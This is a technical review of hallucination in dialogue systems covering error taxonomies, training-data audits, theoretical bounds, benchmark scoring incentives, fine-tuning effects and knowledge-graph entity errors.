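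Zhang and colleagues have no separate class for irrelevant replies, but such replies can count as input-conflicting hallucinations. The scheme includes the user's instructions in the input, so a reply that misreads the request can conflict with it. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) applies the scheme this way. In its example, a user asks how many times the letter "t" occurs in "Artificial Intelligence", and the model describes the branches of AI research instead. The paper classes this reply as an input-conflicting hallucination, whether or not the description is accurate.

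However, Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from several other problems that make replies unhelpful. One is ambiguity, as when a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers "The capital of a European country." Another is a needless "Sorry, I don't know". It is unclear whether "Sounds good" counts as a hallucination under this scheme. It fails to answer the request, but it is hard to say what it conflicts with.

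### Grice's maxims and the older lists of chatbot errors

Before dialogue researchers talked much about hallucination, they had a theory that separated these faults. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people normally expect one another to follow four maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true, and don't say things for which you lack evidence.
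- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear.

"J. K. Rowling wrote it" breaks the maxim of quality because it is false. An invented detail that happens to be right also breaks this maxim if the speaker had no grounds for it. "Chocolate is made from cocoa" is true and well supported, but it breaks the maxim of relation when the user has asked about a novel. The answer about the capital of a European country breaks the maxim of quantity, and a garbled sentence breaks the maxim of manner.

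Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, used the maxims to classify real errors. In 1,146 conversations between 116 people and a Japanese chat system, annotators marked the replies after which it was hard to continue, and the researchers sorted these breakdowns into 16 types. A reply such as "When was your last trip?" to a question about hobbies breaks the maxim of relation. The researchers put contradictions under quality, which makes sense because two contradictory statements can't both be true. But in their example, the system says it is nice to go shopping alone and later that it is fun to go with somebody, and a person could well believe both.

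Grice's maxims were better for explaining errors than for labelling them. When three annotators each classified 580 replies, their average agreement was only 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa. In *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021) suggest that the maxims are hard to apply because conversations with machines contain so many errors that they no longer resemble human ones. A system may not even produce the kind of reply the user's message calls for.

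Their revised scheme therefore separates violations of form from violations of content. If a user asks "What do you eat?" and the system answers "I like sports", the reply has the wrong form because it lacks the type of answer the question requires. Violations of content include self-contradiction and wrong information (their example calls Bob Dylan a member of the Beatles). On the same 599 replies, agreement between two expert annotators rose from 0.19 with the Grice-based scheme to 0.57 with the new one. None of the 17 error types in the new scheme is called hallucination.

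*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) presents ABC-Eval, a method in which annotators mark whether each chatbot turn in a conversation shows any of 16 behaviours. Only the label for factual errors mentions hallucinating. Ignoring the user, introducing something irrelevant, contradicting oneself and contradicting the user each have a separate label.

### Three disputed replies

The table applies these schemes to replies (e) and (f) from the earlier example and to a new reply, (g). In (g), the system says it has never heard of the book, although it told the user earlier, "I loved it as a child".

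| Scheme | (e) "Sounds good." | (f) "Chocolate is made from cocoa." | (g) "I've never heard of it." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination | Neither, since it makes no claim | Extrinsic by the letter | Intrinsic, since it contradicts the history |
| Grice's maxims | Breaks relation | Breaks relation | Breaks quality |
| *DiaHalu* (Chen and colleagues) | Irrelevance, or incoherence because it doesn't suit the context | Irrelevance | Incoherence |
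| *Siren's Song* (Zhang and colleagues) | Input-conflicting, or merely uninformative | Input-conflicting if it misreads the request | Context-conflicting |
| Higashinaka and colleagues' 2021 scheme | Ignored question | Ignored question | Self-contradiction |
| ABC-Eval (Finch and colleagues) | Ignores the user | Ignores the user, and perhaps irrelevant | Self-contradiction |

The schemes treat reply (g) fairly consistently. All of them can classify it, and the three that are about hallucination all count it as one. A reader can spot the problem without knowing anything about the world. The schemes differ on replies (e) and (f). Even the definition of hallucination as confident error doesn't clearly exclude "Sounds good", because a test that compares replies with the right answer would mark it wrong for not naming Dahl.

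Nonsense is harder to place because the word covers several things. Ji and colleagues' standard definition of hallucination includes "nonsensical" content, as do several other published definitions collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024). Higashinaka and colleagues' 2015 examples of system replies include "Chu-Chu", which means nothing, "I am good at raining", which is grammatical but makes no sense, and "It's good to have a disease", which is intelligible but absurd. Only the last makes a claim that can be checked, and it is reasonable to call it a hallucination for the same reason as any other false statement. The other two are failures of language, which are rare in later systems. Finch and colleagues found that less than 1% of replies from four chatbots, all now old, were hard to interpret.

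### The case for a broad definition

Finch and colleagues also provide the best evidence that irrelevance and contradiction deserve attention. They collected 400 conversations of about 30 turns each between students and the four chatbots, and the students rated the quality of each conversation. Separate annotators then labelled the chatbots' behaviours. The labels for relevance and consistency predicted the students' ratings well, but those for factual accuracy predicted them poorly. Violations of common sense were among the strongest predictors.

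These results suggest that removing every factual error, and nothing else, might not make the conversations much better in users' eyes. But the students were chatting about whatever they liked, so they may not have noticed a wrong date and had little reason to care about one. Someone asking a support chatbot about a refund would care a great deal about a wrong answer, but might rate the conversation highly until the refund failed to arrive. The ratings measure how a conversation felt, and it can feel fine even when the chatbot has said something false but convincing.

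Chen and colleagues add that a model can fail in a conversation in ways it can't in a single answer. It has to keep track of what both sides have said and notice when the topic changes. Tests made up of isolated questions can't show whether it does, which is a good reason to test whole conversations. But this doesn't settle whether to call these failures hallucinations.

### The case for a narrow one

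Counting irrelevant replies as hallucinations can greatly change a chatbot's hallucination rate. In Finch and colleagues' study, the chatbot BlenderBot 2 presented false facts in less than 1% of its turns, even though it used factual knowledge in about 20% of them. Slightly more than 10% of its turns were not relevant to the conversation. Its hallucination rate is therefore below 1% if only false facts count, and above 10% if irrelevant replies count too. The higher rate would be almost no help in judging whether to trust the chatbot's facts.

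The faults also need different tests. An evaluator needs the snippet or a source of facts to check a false statement, but only the dialogue history to find a contradiction. Identifying an irrelevant reply requires judging what the user wanted. For example, when Chen and colleagues tried giving detectors web search results, they did so only for the factual and mathematics conversations, because the other two kinds had no specialist knowledge to look up.

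GPT-4's ability to identify the class of each hallucination varied widely between classes. Its F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more errors and falls as it raises more false alarms, was 55.7 on reasoning errors, 29.4 on non-factual replies, 25.0 on incoherence, 5.7 on irrelevance and 4.7 on overreliance. The combined score of 32.3 describes none of these well. Newer models would probably do better, but an average over such different tasks would still be hard to interpret.

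In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) restrict the subject to content that can be true or false, which excludes replies like "Sounds good". They also compare the classes in many published schemes and find that these don't match one to one. DiaHalu and FELM both have a class for irrelevance, for example, but many others have no equivalent.

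It is less certain whether the errors in a narrow group share a cause. Higashinaka and colleagues' 2021 study weakly suggests that false statements and self-contradictions tend to occur in the same systems. Among the errors of a neural chatbot modelled on Meta's BlenderBot, 30% were wrong information and 27% were self-contradictions, while only 1% were ignored questions. In two of the three older systems they examined, ignored questions made up more than a fifth of the errors, and wrong information was almost absent. The third older system doesn't fit this pattern, since more than half of its errors were wrong information. The figures for the neural chatbot also come from just ten conversations.

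Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that models contradict themselves when they lose track of the context or fail to pick out the relevant part of it. A model with that problem might well drift off topic too, so self-contradiction could have more in common with irrelevance than with a factual error about Afonso II's mother. The causes of irrelevant replies need separate evidence, and a definition that assumed those causes would make the evidence harder to interpret.

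The tests are a firmer basis for deciding what counts as a hallucination. A reply that contradicts the dialogue history fails a comparison with a text, just as one that contradicts the snippet does, so it makes sense to count it as a hallucination. Corrections are an exception. Suppose the system first answers "J. K. Rowling wrote it", the user asks whether it is sure, and the system answers "Sorry, Roald Dahl wrote it." The second reply contradicts the history, so the definition taken literally makes it an intrinsic hallucination, but it is true and the snippet supports it. An annotator should mark only the first reply as an error.

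Irrelevance is better recorded as a separate fault from hallucination. "Sounds good" makes no claim that could be checked, and the cocoa remark is true. Finch and colleagues' ratings suggest that irrelevance may be the bigger problem in casual conversation. A reply can also have both faults. If the system had answered the question about the novel by saying that chocolate is made from potatoes, the reply would be both irrelevant and false. ABC-Eval can easily record both faults because its annotators mark each behaviour separately.

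## Do models learn to hallucinate from their training?

Language models learn by imitating text, so a dialogue system trained on conversations in which people make things up can learn to do the same. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) measured how often people in three well-known collections of conversations went beyond the knowledge they were given, then checked whether models trained on those collections did so more often. The models are small and old by today's standards, but the same two annotators judged both the human and the model responses.

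### How often people go beyond the snippet

In all three collections, paid crowd workers chatted in pairs with relevant text in front of them. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one worker (the apprentice) asked about a topic, and the other (the wizard) answered using a snippet of about 27 words. CMU-DoG workers discussed a film using a section of its Wikipedia article, or tried to persuade their partner to watch it. TopicalChat workers had around 300 words of facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles.

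The annotators refined BEGIN's categories by separating wholly hallucinated replies from partly hallucinated ones, in which the snippet supports some of the content. They also set apart "uncooperative" replies, which the snippet supports but which break Grice's maxims. In one example, the apprentice can't find a job, is thinking of retraining as a counsellor, and asks what the wizard does. The wizard answers that marketing is used to create a customer and keep them happy.

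Two linguistics students labelled 200 randomly chosen training replies from each collection. They found that 62.0% of the replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% from CMU-DoG and 63.9% from TopicalChat were wholly or partly hallucinated. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.83 for the three collections in that order. Four crowd workers also labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and put the rate at 74.4%, with a lower agreement of 0.75.

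Speakers disclosed an opinion, a feeling or a personal experience in 50.9% of the hallucinated replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% of those in CMU-DoG and 61.5% of those in TopicalChat. In one Wizard of Wikipedia conversation, the apprentice is afraid of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs. The snippet only defines surfing, but the wizard answers, "I absolutely love to surf". Without these disclosures, the hallucination rate for Wizard of Wikipedia would fall from 62% to roughly 30%, though perhaps not quite that far, because a reply that shares an opinion can also add an unsupported fact.

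The wizard may well have been telling the truth about surfing, but the same reply from a model is false, at least if a user takes it literally. Even honest human conversation can therefore train a model to generate false claims about itself.

### How often the models did it

Dziri and colleagues trained three models on each collection. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, receives the snippet and the dialogue history as one sequence. DoHA processes the two separately before combining them. CTRL adds signals to GPT-2 that steer it towards an objective voice and wording that overlaps with the snippet. The two students then labelled 200 of each model's replies to test conversations. The table gives the percentage of replies under each label.

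| Replies from | Wizard of Wikipedia: wholly hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total hallucinated | Uncooperative | CMU-DoG: total hallucinated | TopicalChat: total hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 8.5 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 3.6 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 7.1 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

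GPT-2 hallucinated more than the people whose dialogues it was trained on. Its total hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia was 19.2 points higher, according to the paper's table, though the text mislabels this as the increase in "full" hallucination. Wholly hallucinated replies were in fact 46.3 points more common, while partly hallucinated ones were rarer. People often mixed the snippet with remarks of their own, whereas GPT-2 more often didn't use the snippet at all. For example, when a user asked what it thought about cinematography, GPT-2 replied that it was in school for the subject and had been doing photography for over 15 years.

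The evidence that models in general amplify hallucination is weaker. With 200 replies, chance alone can move a figure near 62% by almost seven points in either direction. GPT-2's increases and DoHA's increase on TopicalChat are too large to be explained by chance, but DoHA's smaller increases on the other two collections could be. CTRL matched the human rate on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL hallucinated much less than people did, but 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative. Most of these copied large pieces of the snippet without adapting them to the conversation. Measuring only faithfulness would have greatly overstated the quality of CTRL's replies.

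Dziri and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several reasons why a model might hallucinate more than its training data. One is exposure bias, which arises because a model trains on human-written text but has to continue its own. Others are unreliable training examples, random sampling of words, and habits picked up from internet text in pretraining. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, warn that such causes can combine, for example when incomplete training data meets unstable word selection.

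### What happens when the data improve

A better test of the data's influence is to change the data and train the same model again. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) did this with about 5,600 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. Ten trained crowd workers replaced unsupported content with paraphrases of the snippet. If the snippet didn't answer the question, the wizard had to say so and offer something relevant from the snippet. The wizard also spoke as a bot. In the surfing conversation, the new wizard says that a virtual bot can't surf, sympathises about the sharks, and explains how a surfer rides a wave towards the shore.

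The workers labelled 71.4% of the wizards' original replies as hallucinated, and they edited 84.7% of all the wizards' replies. They also edited 28.1% of the apprentices' messages, mostly because these no longer fitted the new replies. Other workers checked 500 of the edited replies and found hallucination in only 5.6%.

Dziri and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, on each version of the data. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of its replies after training on the original conversations and in 23.2% after training on FaithDial. The FaithDial model also hallucinated less on TopicalChat's test conversations, in 41.0% of its replies compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%.

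Changing the data removed more than half of T5's hallucinations in the first comparison. The remaining 23.2% is about four times the rate in the rewritten data, so copying bad examples can't be the whole explanation. But T5 didn't always hallucinate more often than its training data. After training on the original conversations, its rate was 55.8%, below the 71.4% that the workers found in those conversations. These comparisons between model and data are rough, because the models' raters followed a different procedure from the workers who labelled the data.

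FaithDial also trained models to reply as bots that may decline a question, so some of the improvement comes from this new convention. On questions that the snippet couldn't answer, the best FaithDial model responded appropriately 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original data, though the two also differed in training method.

An automatic judge put T5's hallucination rate after training on FaithDial at 4.3%, while the human raters put it at 23.2%. Dziri and colleagues had trained the judge on examples from the same project, using the rewritten replies as good examples, so it may have learned to recognise the style of those replies as well as their faithfulness.

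### Why error-free text would not be enough

Crowd workers can rewrite a few thousand conversations, but not all the text used in a large language model's pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that even perfect text would not prevent hallucination at that stage.

Their argument concerns models that come reasonably close to the aim of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the language as a whole. This excludes two kinds of model that never err: one that always answers "I don't know", and one that only recites error-free training text.

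It begins with an easier task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them random errors, and sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. If *E* is the set of plausible errors and |*E*| is their number, the rule is to accept a statement whose probability is above 1/|*E*|. With *V* as the set of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

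err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly (the subscript stands for "Is-It-Valid"). The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The proof covers the two ways to misclassify a statement. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. That error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the pile, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the model rejects valid statements, some of the training text lies below the threshold, and a well-calibrated model must then produce about as much of its own output below the threshold. Valid statements can contribute a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|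 to that output, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be errors.

For example, suppose a model is asked for people's birthdays and must answer with a date or "I don't know". Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model sorts 10% of the pile wrongly and δ is 0.01, it must generate errors at least 18% of the time.

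A model could escape the bound by being badly calibrated, which would mean a large δ, but pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could reduce its training loss simply by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday from their name. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

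The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is an estimate of how much the model never saw, based on a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others are probably missing from it. The estimate does not imply that models forget facts they saw only once.

The exact bound subtracts some small terms, including (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This term is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million, so the simple 20% rule needs a very large amount of text.

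The theory fits the fact that models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them constantly. It fits invented references less well. People mention their publications in many places, so few should appear just once, yet models are notorious for making references up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue of titles. The bound is a minimum, so extra errors don't contradict it, but they show that it leaves out an important cause. The revised version also cites experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted link between facts that appear only once, calibration and hallucination.

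A poor model can also fail on a learnable pattern. For example, DeepSeek-V3 had trouble counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

For dialogue systems, the argument about one-off facts applies best to questions that come without a snippet. The training text probably names the author of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* thousands of times, but it may never give the birthday of a minor illustrator. If a snippet supplies that birthday, the model only has to find and repeat it, which is a skill it can learn. The argument therefore does little to explain why a model contradicts a snippet. Kalai and colleagues' general inequality covers prompts, but it assumes that the training text consists of valid dialogues with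 the same mix of prompts that users will send. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails.

According to *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth and counts anything in the source of the training documents as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia did not contain. The 2025 argument treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but its bound holds under either definition because it assumes that all the training text is valid.

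Some theorists argue that no model can avoid hallucination. Cossio (2025) summarises one such proof in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. For any computable model, there is a set of correct answers that the model will fail to match on at least one question, however long it trains. But the proof is based on each question having exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" generally counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. They point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The two results are compatible because they define hallucination differently, and the second is more relevant to someone who would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

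### How scoring rewards a guess

Later training stages could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday has a higher expected score (1/365) than admitting ignorance.

If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score of answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. "I don't know" always scores zero. The table shows the expected score of answering at four levels of confidence.

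| Points lost for a wrong answer | 20% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure | Worth answering if more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0% sure |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 50% sure |
| 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 75% sure |
| 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 90% sure |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. Measured by accuracy alone, the second model scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first still scores 60 and the second drops to 28.

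On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that ranking by accuracy put OpenAI's o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini even though it made far more errors. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined the other 63.2%. When the instructions stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

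They also examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

One experiment tested this incentive on four reasoning models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if its two replies disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, which fell from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under an open rubric, which penalized errors, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points per error, so they would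 have scored higher by never answering.

This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing. It is weaker evidence that the tests caused today's hallucinations, because the experiment changed how finished models were scored and didn't train new ones. Concluding that the tests were a cause requires the plausible assumption that developers choose data and methods partly by benchmark results. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how sure they want an assistant to be.

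### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Training a model on examples beyond its knowledge may also encourage it to guess. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of good answers. People or other models write these answers, and some contain facts that the model doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on such answers teaches a model to make things up.

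The researchers first tested which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already give correctly. They used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each question, and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. For example, when asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model gave answers such as Louisiana and New Mexico, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. The researchers divided known facts into three groups by how reliably the model answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of the same size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. Because the copies always gave an answer, a fall in accuracy meant more false answers.

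The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. Each unknown fact the model learned lowered accuracy by about as much as a known one raised it.

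The damage was worst when the model trained only on facts it didn't know. On the test questions that the original model had answered most reliably, it still got 95.6% right after a short period of this training, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Long training alone doesn't explain the drop, because a copy trained equally long on facts the model partly knew still scored 97.5%.

The effect also extended to unrelated kinds of questions. Training on unknown answers to questions like "Where is this place?" could make the model worse at answering questions like "Who founded this company?" Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned a general tendency to give answers that were not based on its existing knowledge.

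They then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". With equal numbers of known and unknown examples, the ordinary copy answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The new copy answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of all the questions. It was less accurate overall, but it gave false answers to about 22% of the questions, against 57% for the ordinary copy. This small experiment shows that changing the training can produce the trade-off that Kalai and colleagues describe.

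Kang and colleagues reached a related result in 2024. As Gekhman and colleagues summarise it, a fine-tuned model that meets an unfamiliar question imitates the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning, whether those were confident statements or admissions of ignorance. On this account, even a true answer can teach the model to guess if the model did not already know it.

Several other studies suggest the same thing. Gekhman and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on well-known facts made models more factual than fine-tuning on obscure ones. Another study found that fine-tuning on text written with the help of retrieved documents made a model less factual, possibly because the documents introduced new facts. The developers of Llama 3, Meta's language model, deliberately matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes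 a widely held view that would explain these results, namely that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and mainly learn how to use it afterwards.

The mechanism is less certain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. If a model has just learned that an obscure poet was born in Tromsø, it may become more likely to name Tromsø when someone asks about a different poet. This error would come from applying a new fact too widely rather than from a general habit of guessing, though both could happen at once. The 2025 paper criticizes earlier experiments for mostly mixing several types of knowledge in training and testing only short factual questions, and it studies each type separately.

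Gekhman and colleagues also used only one model and no conversations, so their percentages may not carry over to a chat assistant. Their result does suggest a second way Wizard of Wikipedia could have harmed the models trained on it. When a wizard added a fact from memory, the model had to produce something that wasn't in the snippet and that the model may not have learned in pretraining. The audit can't show how often this happened, because its labels record whether the snippet supports a reply, not whether the model knew the fact.

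## Why do dialogue models name the wrong person, place or thing?

Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once explains why a model must sometimes guess a name. It doesn't explain why a model guessing who wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* is more likely to name J. K. Rowling than a footballer, or why a model gets a name wrong when the knowledge snippet supplies the right one. Much of the evidence on such errors comes from conversations based on a knowledge graph, where names are fairly easy to check.

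### Hallucination relative to a knowledge graph

The triples in a knowledge graph share entities. Roald Dahl, for example, is the author in the triples for *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, *The BFG* and *James and the Giant Peach*. A program can therefore step from one book to its author and then to another book. Researchers call each step a hop.

*Neural Path Hunter* used OpenDialKG, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowd workers. One worker opened a conversation about a film, book, musician or sports figure, and the other replied using facts one or two hops away in a knowledge graph. The graph came from Freebase, a large public database, and held about 1.2 million triples (facts that each link two items) on 101,000 entities.

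The definitions in *Neural Path Hunter* concern only the part of the graph near the conversation. If the conversation centres on an entity *c*, this part contains everything within *k* hops of *c*. A factual reply hallucinates if no path in that part supports it:

- An extrinsic hallucination introduces a piece of text that matches no triple in the nearby part of the graph.
- An intrinsic hallucination misuses a subject or object from the nearby part, by linking two entities that no direct path connects.

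In one conversation, the speakers have agreed that Dahl wrote *The Witches*, and the model receives the triple about *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. It replies that Dahl also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. Both novels are by H. G. Wells and neither is near Dahl in the graph, so the hallucination is extrinsic.

The paper's example of an intrinsic hallucination is the claim that Jay Roach produced *Meet the Parents*, when the graph connects the two by a different relation. This doesn't quite fit the written definition, because a direct path exists and only the relation is wrong. The example fits a looser reading, in which an intrinsic hallucination takes entities from the nearby graph and combines them wrongly.

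These graph definitions sort errors mainly by where the names come from, while the usual ones depend on whether the snippet contradicts the reply. The reply "J. K. Rowling wrote it" is an intrinsic hallucination in the usual sense, but it is extrinsic under the graph definitions if Rowling is not near the book in the graph. When a graph study reports a high rate of extrinsic hallucination, many of those errors can therefore be plain contradictions of the snippet.

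### How often it happens, and the effect of decoding

To measure these errors, the researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on OpenDialKG, giving it the dialogue history and the relevant triples. They then generated 300 replies with each of five decoding methods, which are rules for choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial sentences and returns the most probable one it finds. Top-20 sampling draws at random from the 20 most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, here 0.5 or 0.9.

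Three trained annotators judged each reply by majority vote, with fairly high agreement (0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). The table gives the percentage of replies under each label.

| Decoding method | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only | Both | Total hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 | 69.0 | 9.7 |
| Beam search | 18.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 25.7 | 68.0 | 6.3 |
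| Nucleus, 0.5 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 33.0 | 59.9 | 7.0 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 25.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 31.7 | 64.7 | 3.7 |
| Top-20 | 28.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 40.3 | 55.0 | 4.7 |

Top-20 sampling produced almost twice as many hallucinated replies as greedy decoding, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The model was the same in both cases, so in many conversations choosing the most likely word at each step must have given a supported reply where random sampling gave a hallucinated one. But more than a fifth of the greedy replies were also hallucinated, and random sampling can't explain those.

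*Neural Path Hunter* also concludes that more varied, less generic replies contain more hallucinations. The two nucleus sampling settings don't fit this pattern well. The 0.9 setting produced fewer generic replies than the 0.5 setting but also slightly fewer hallucinations, though the difference in hallucinations is small enough to be chance.

The training conversations probably contributed too. In 54.8% of OpenDialKG's replies, the worker mentioned an entity that neither the conversation history nor the triples one hop away supported.

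A repair experiment gives some idea of how much hallucination comes from wrong names. The researchers trained a program to flag suspect names, blank them out and fill each gap with a nearby entity from the knowledge graph, leaving the rest of the reply unchanged. Human raters found hallucination in 97.5% of the flagged GPT-2 replies before the repair and in 56.5% afterwards, so changing the names alone fixed about four in ten of these replies. This doesn't show what share of all hallucinations are wrong names, because the program selected replies that seemed to contain them.

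When a user asked about Wayne Rooney's marriage, GPT-2 wrongly replied that he was married to Caroline Wozniacki. The repair program then replaced the person with a country, producing "he is married to United Kingdom", because the United Kingdom was near Rooney in the graph and the program did not consider entity types.

### Finer kinds of wrong name

In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) examined which wrong names a model produces. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on OpenDialKG and took 200 replies generated with each of four decoding methods. Crowd workers classified the errors after seeing examples. The researchers rejected 21% of this work as poor, and agreement on the rest was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha.

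In their running example, a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*, and the right answer is Christopher Nolan. The kinds of error differ in what takes Nolan's place:

- **Extrinsic-soft:** a similar entity from outside the nearby graph, such as Steven Spielberg.
- **Extrinsic-hard:** a dissimilar entity of the same broad type from outside the nearby graph, such as Joe Biden.
- **Extrinsic-grouped:** an entity of a different but related type from outside the nearby graph, such as the company Warner Bros.
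- **Intrinsic-soft:** a closely related entity from the nearby graph, such as *The Dark Knight Rises*.
- **Intrinsic-hard:** a distantly related entity from the nearby graph, such as the United States, where Nolan holds citizenship.
- **Intrinsic-repetitive:** a related entity from the nearby graph that has already come up in the conversation, such as *Batman Begins*.
- **History-corrupted:** an extrinsic or intrinsic error that follows wrong names in earlier turns, for example after someone has called *Spider-Man* the sequel to *The Dark Knight Rises*.

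The table gives the rates that Das and colleagues report, in per cent.

| Kind of error | Greedy | Beam search | Nucleus, 0.5 | Nucleus, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | 10.9 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Extrinsic-hard | 3.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Extrinsic-grouped | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Intrinsic-soft | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Intrinsic-hard | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
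| History-corrupted, extrinsic | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| History-corrupted, intrinsic | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 21.1 | 20.6 | 36.9 | 31.6 |

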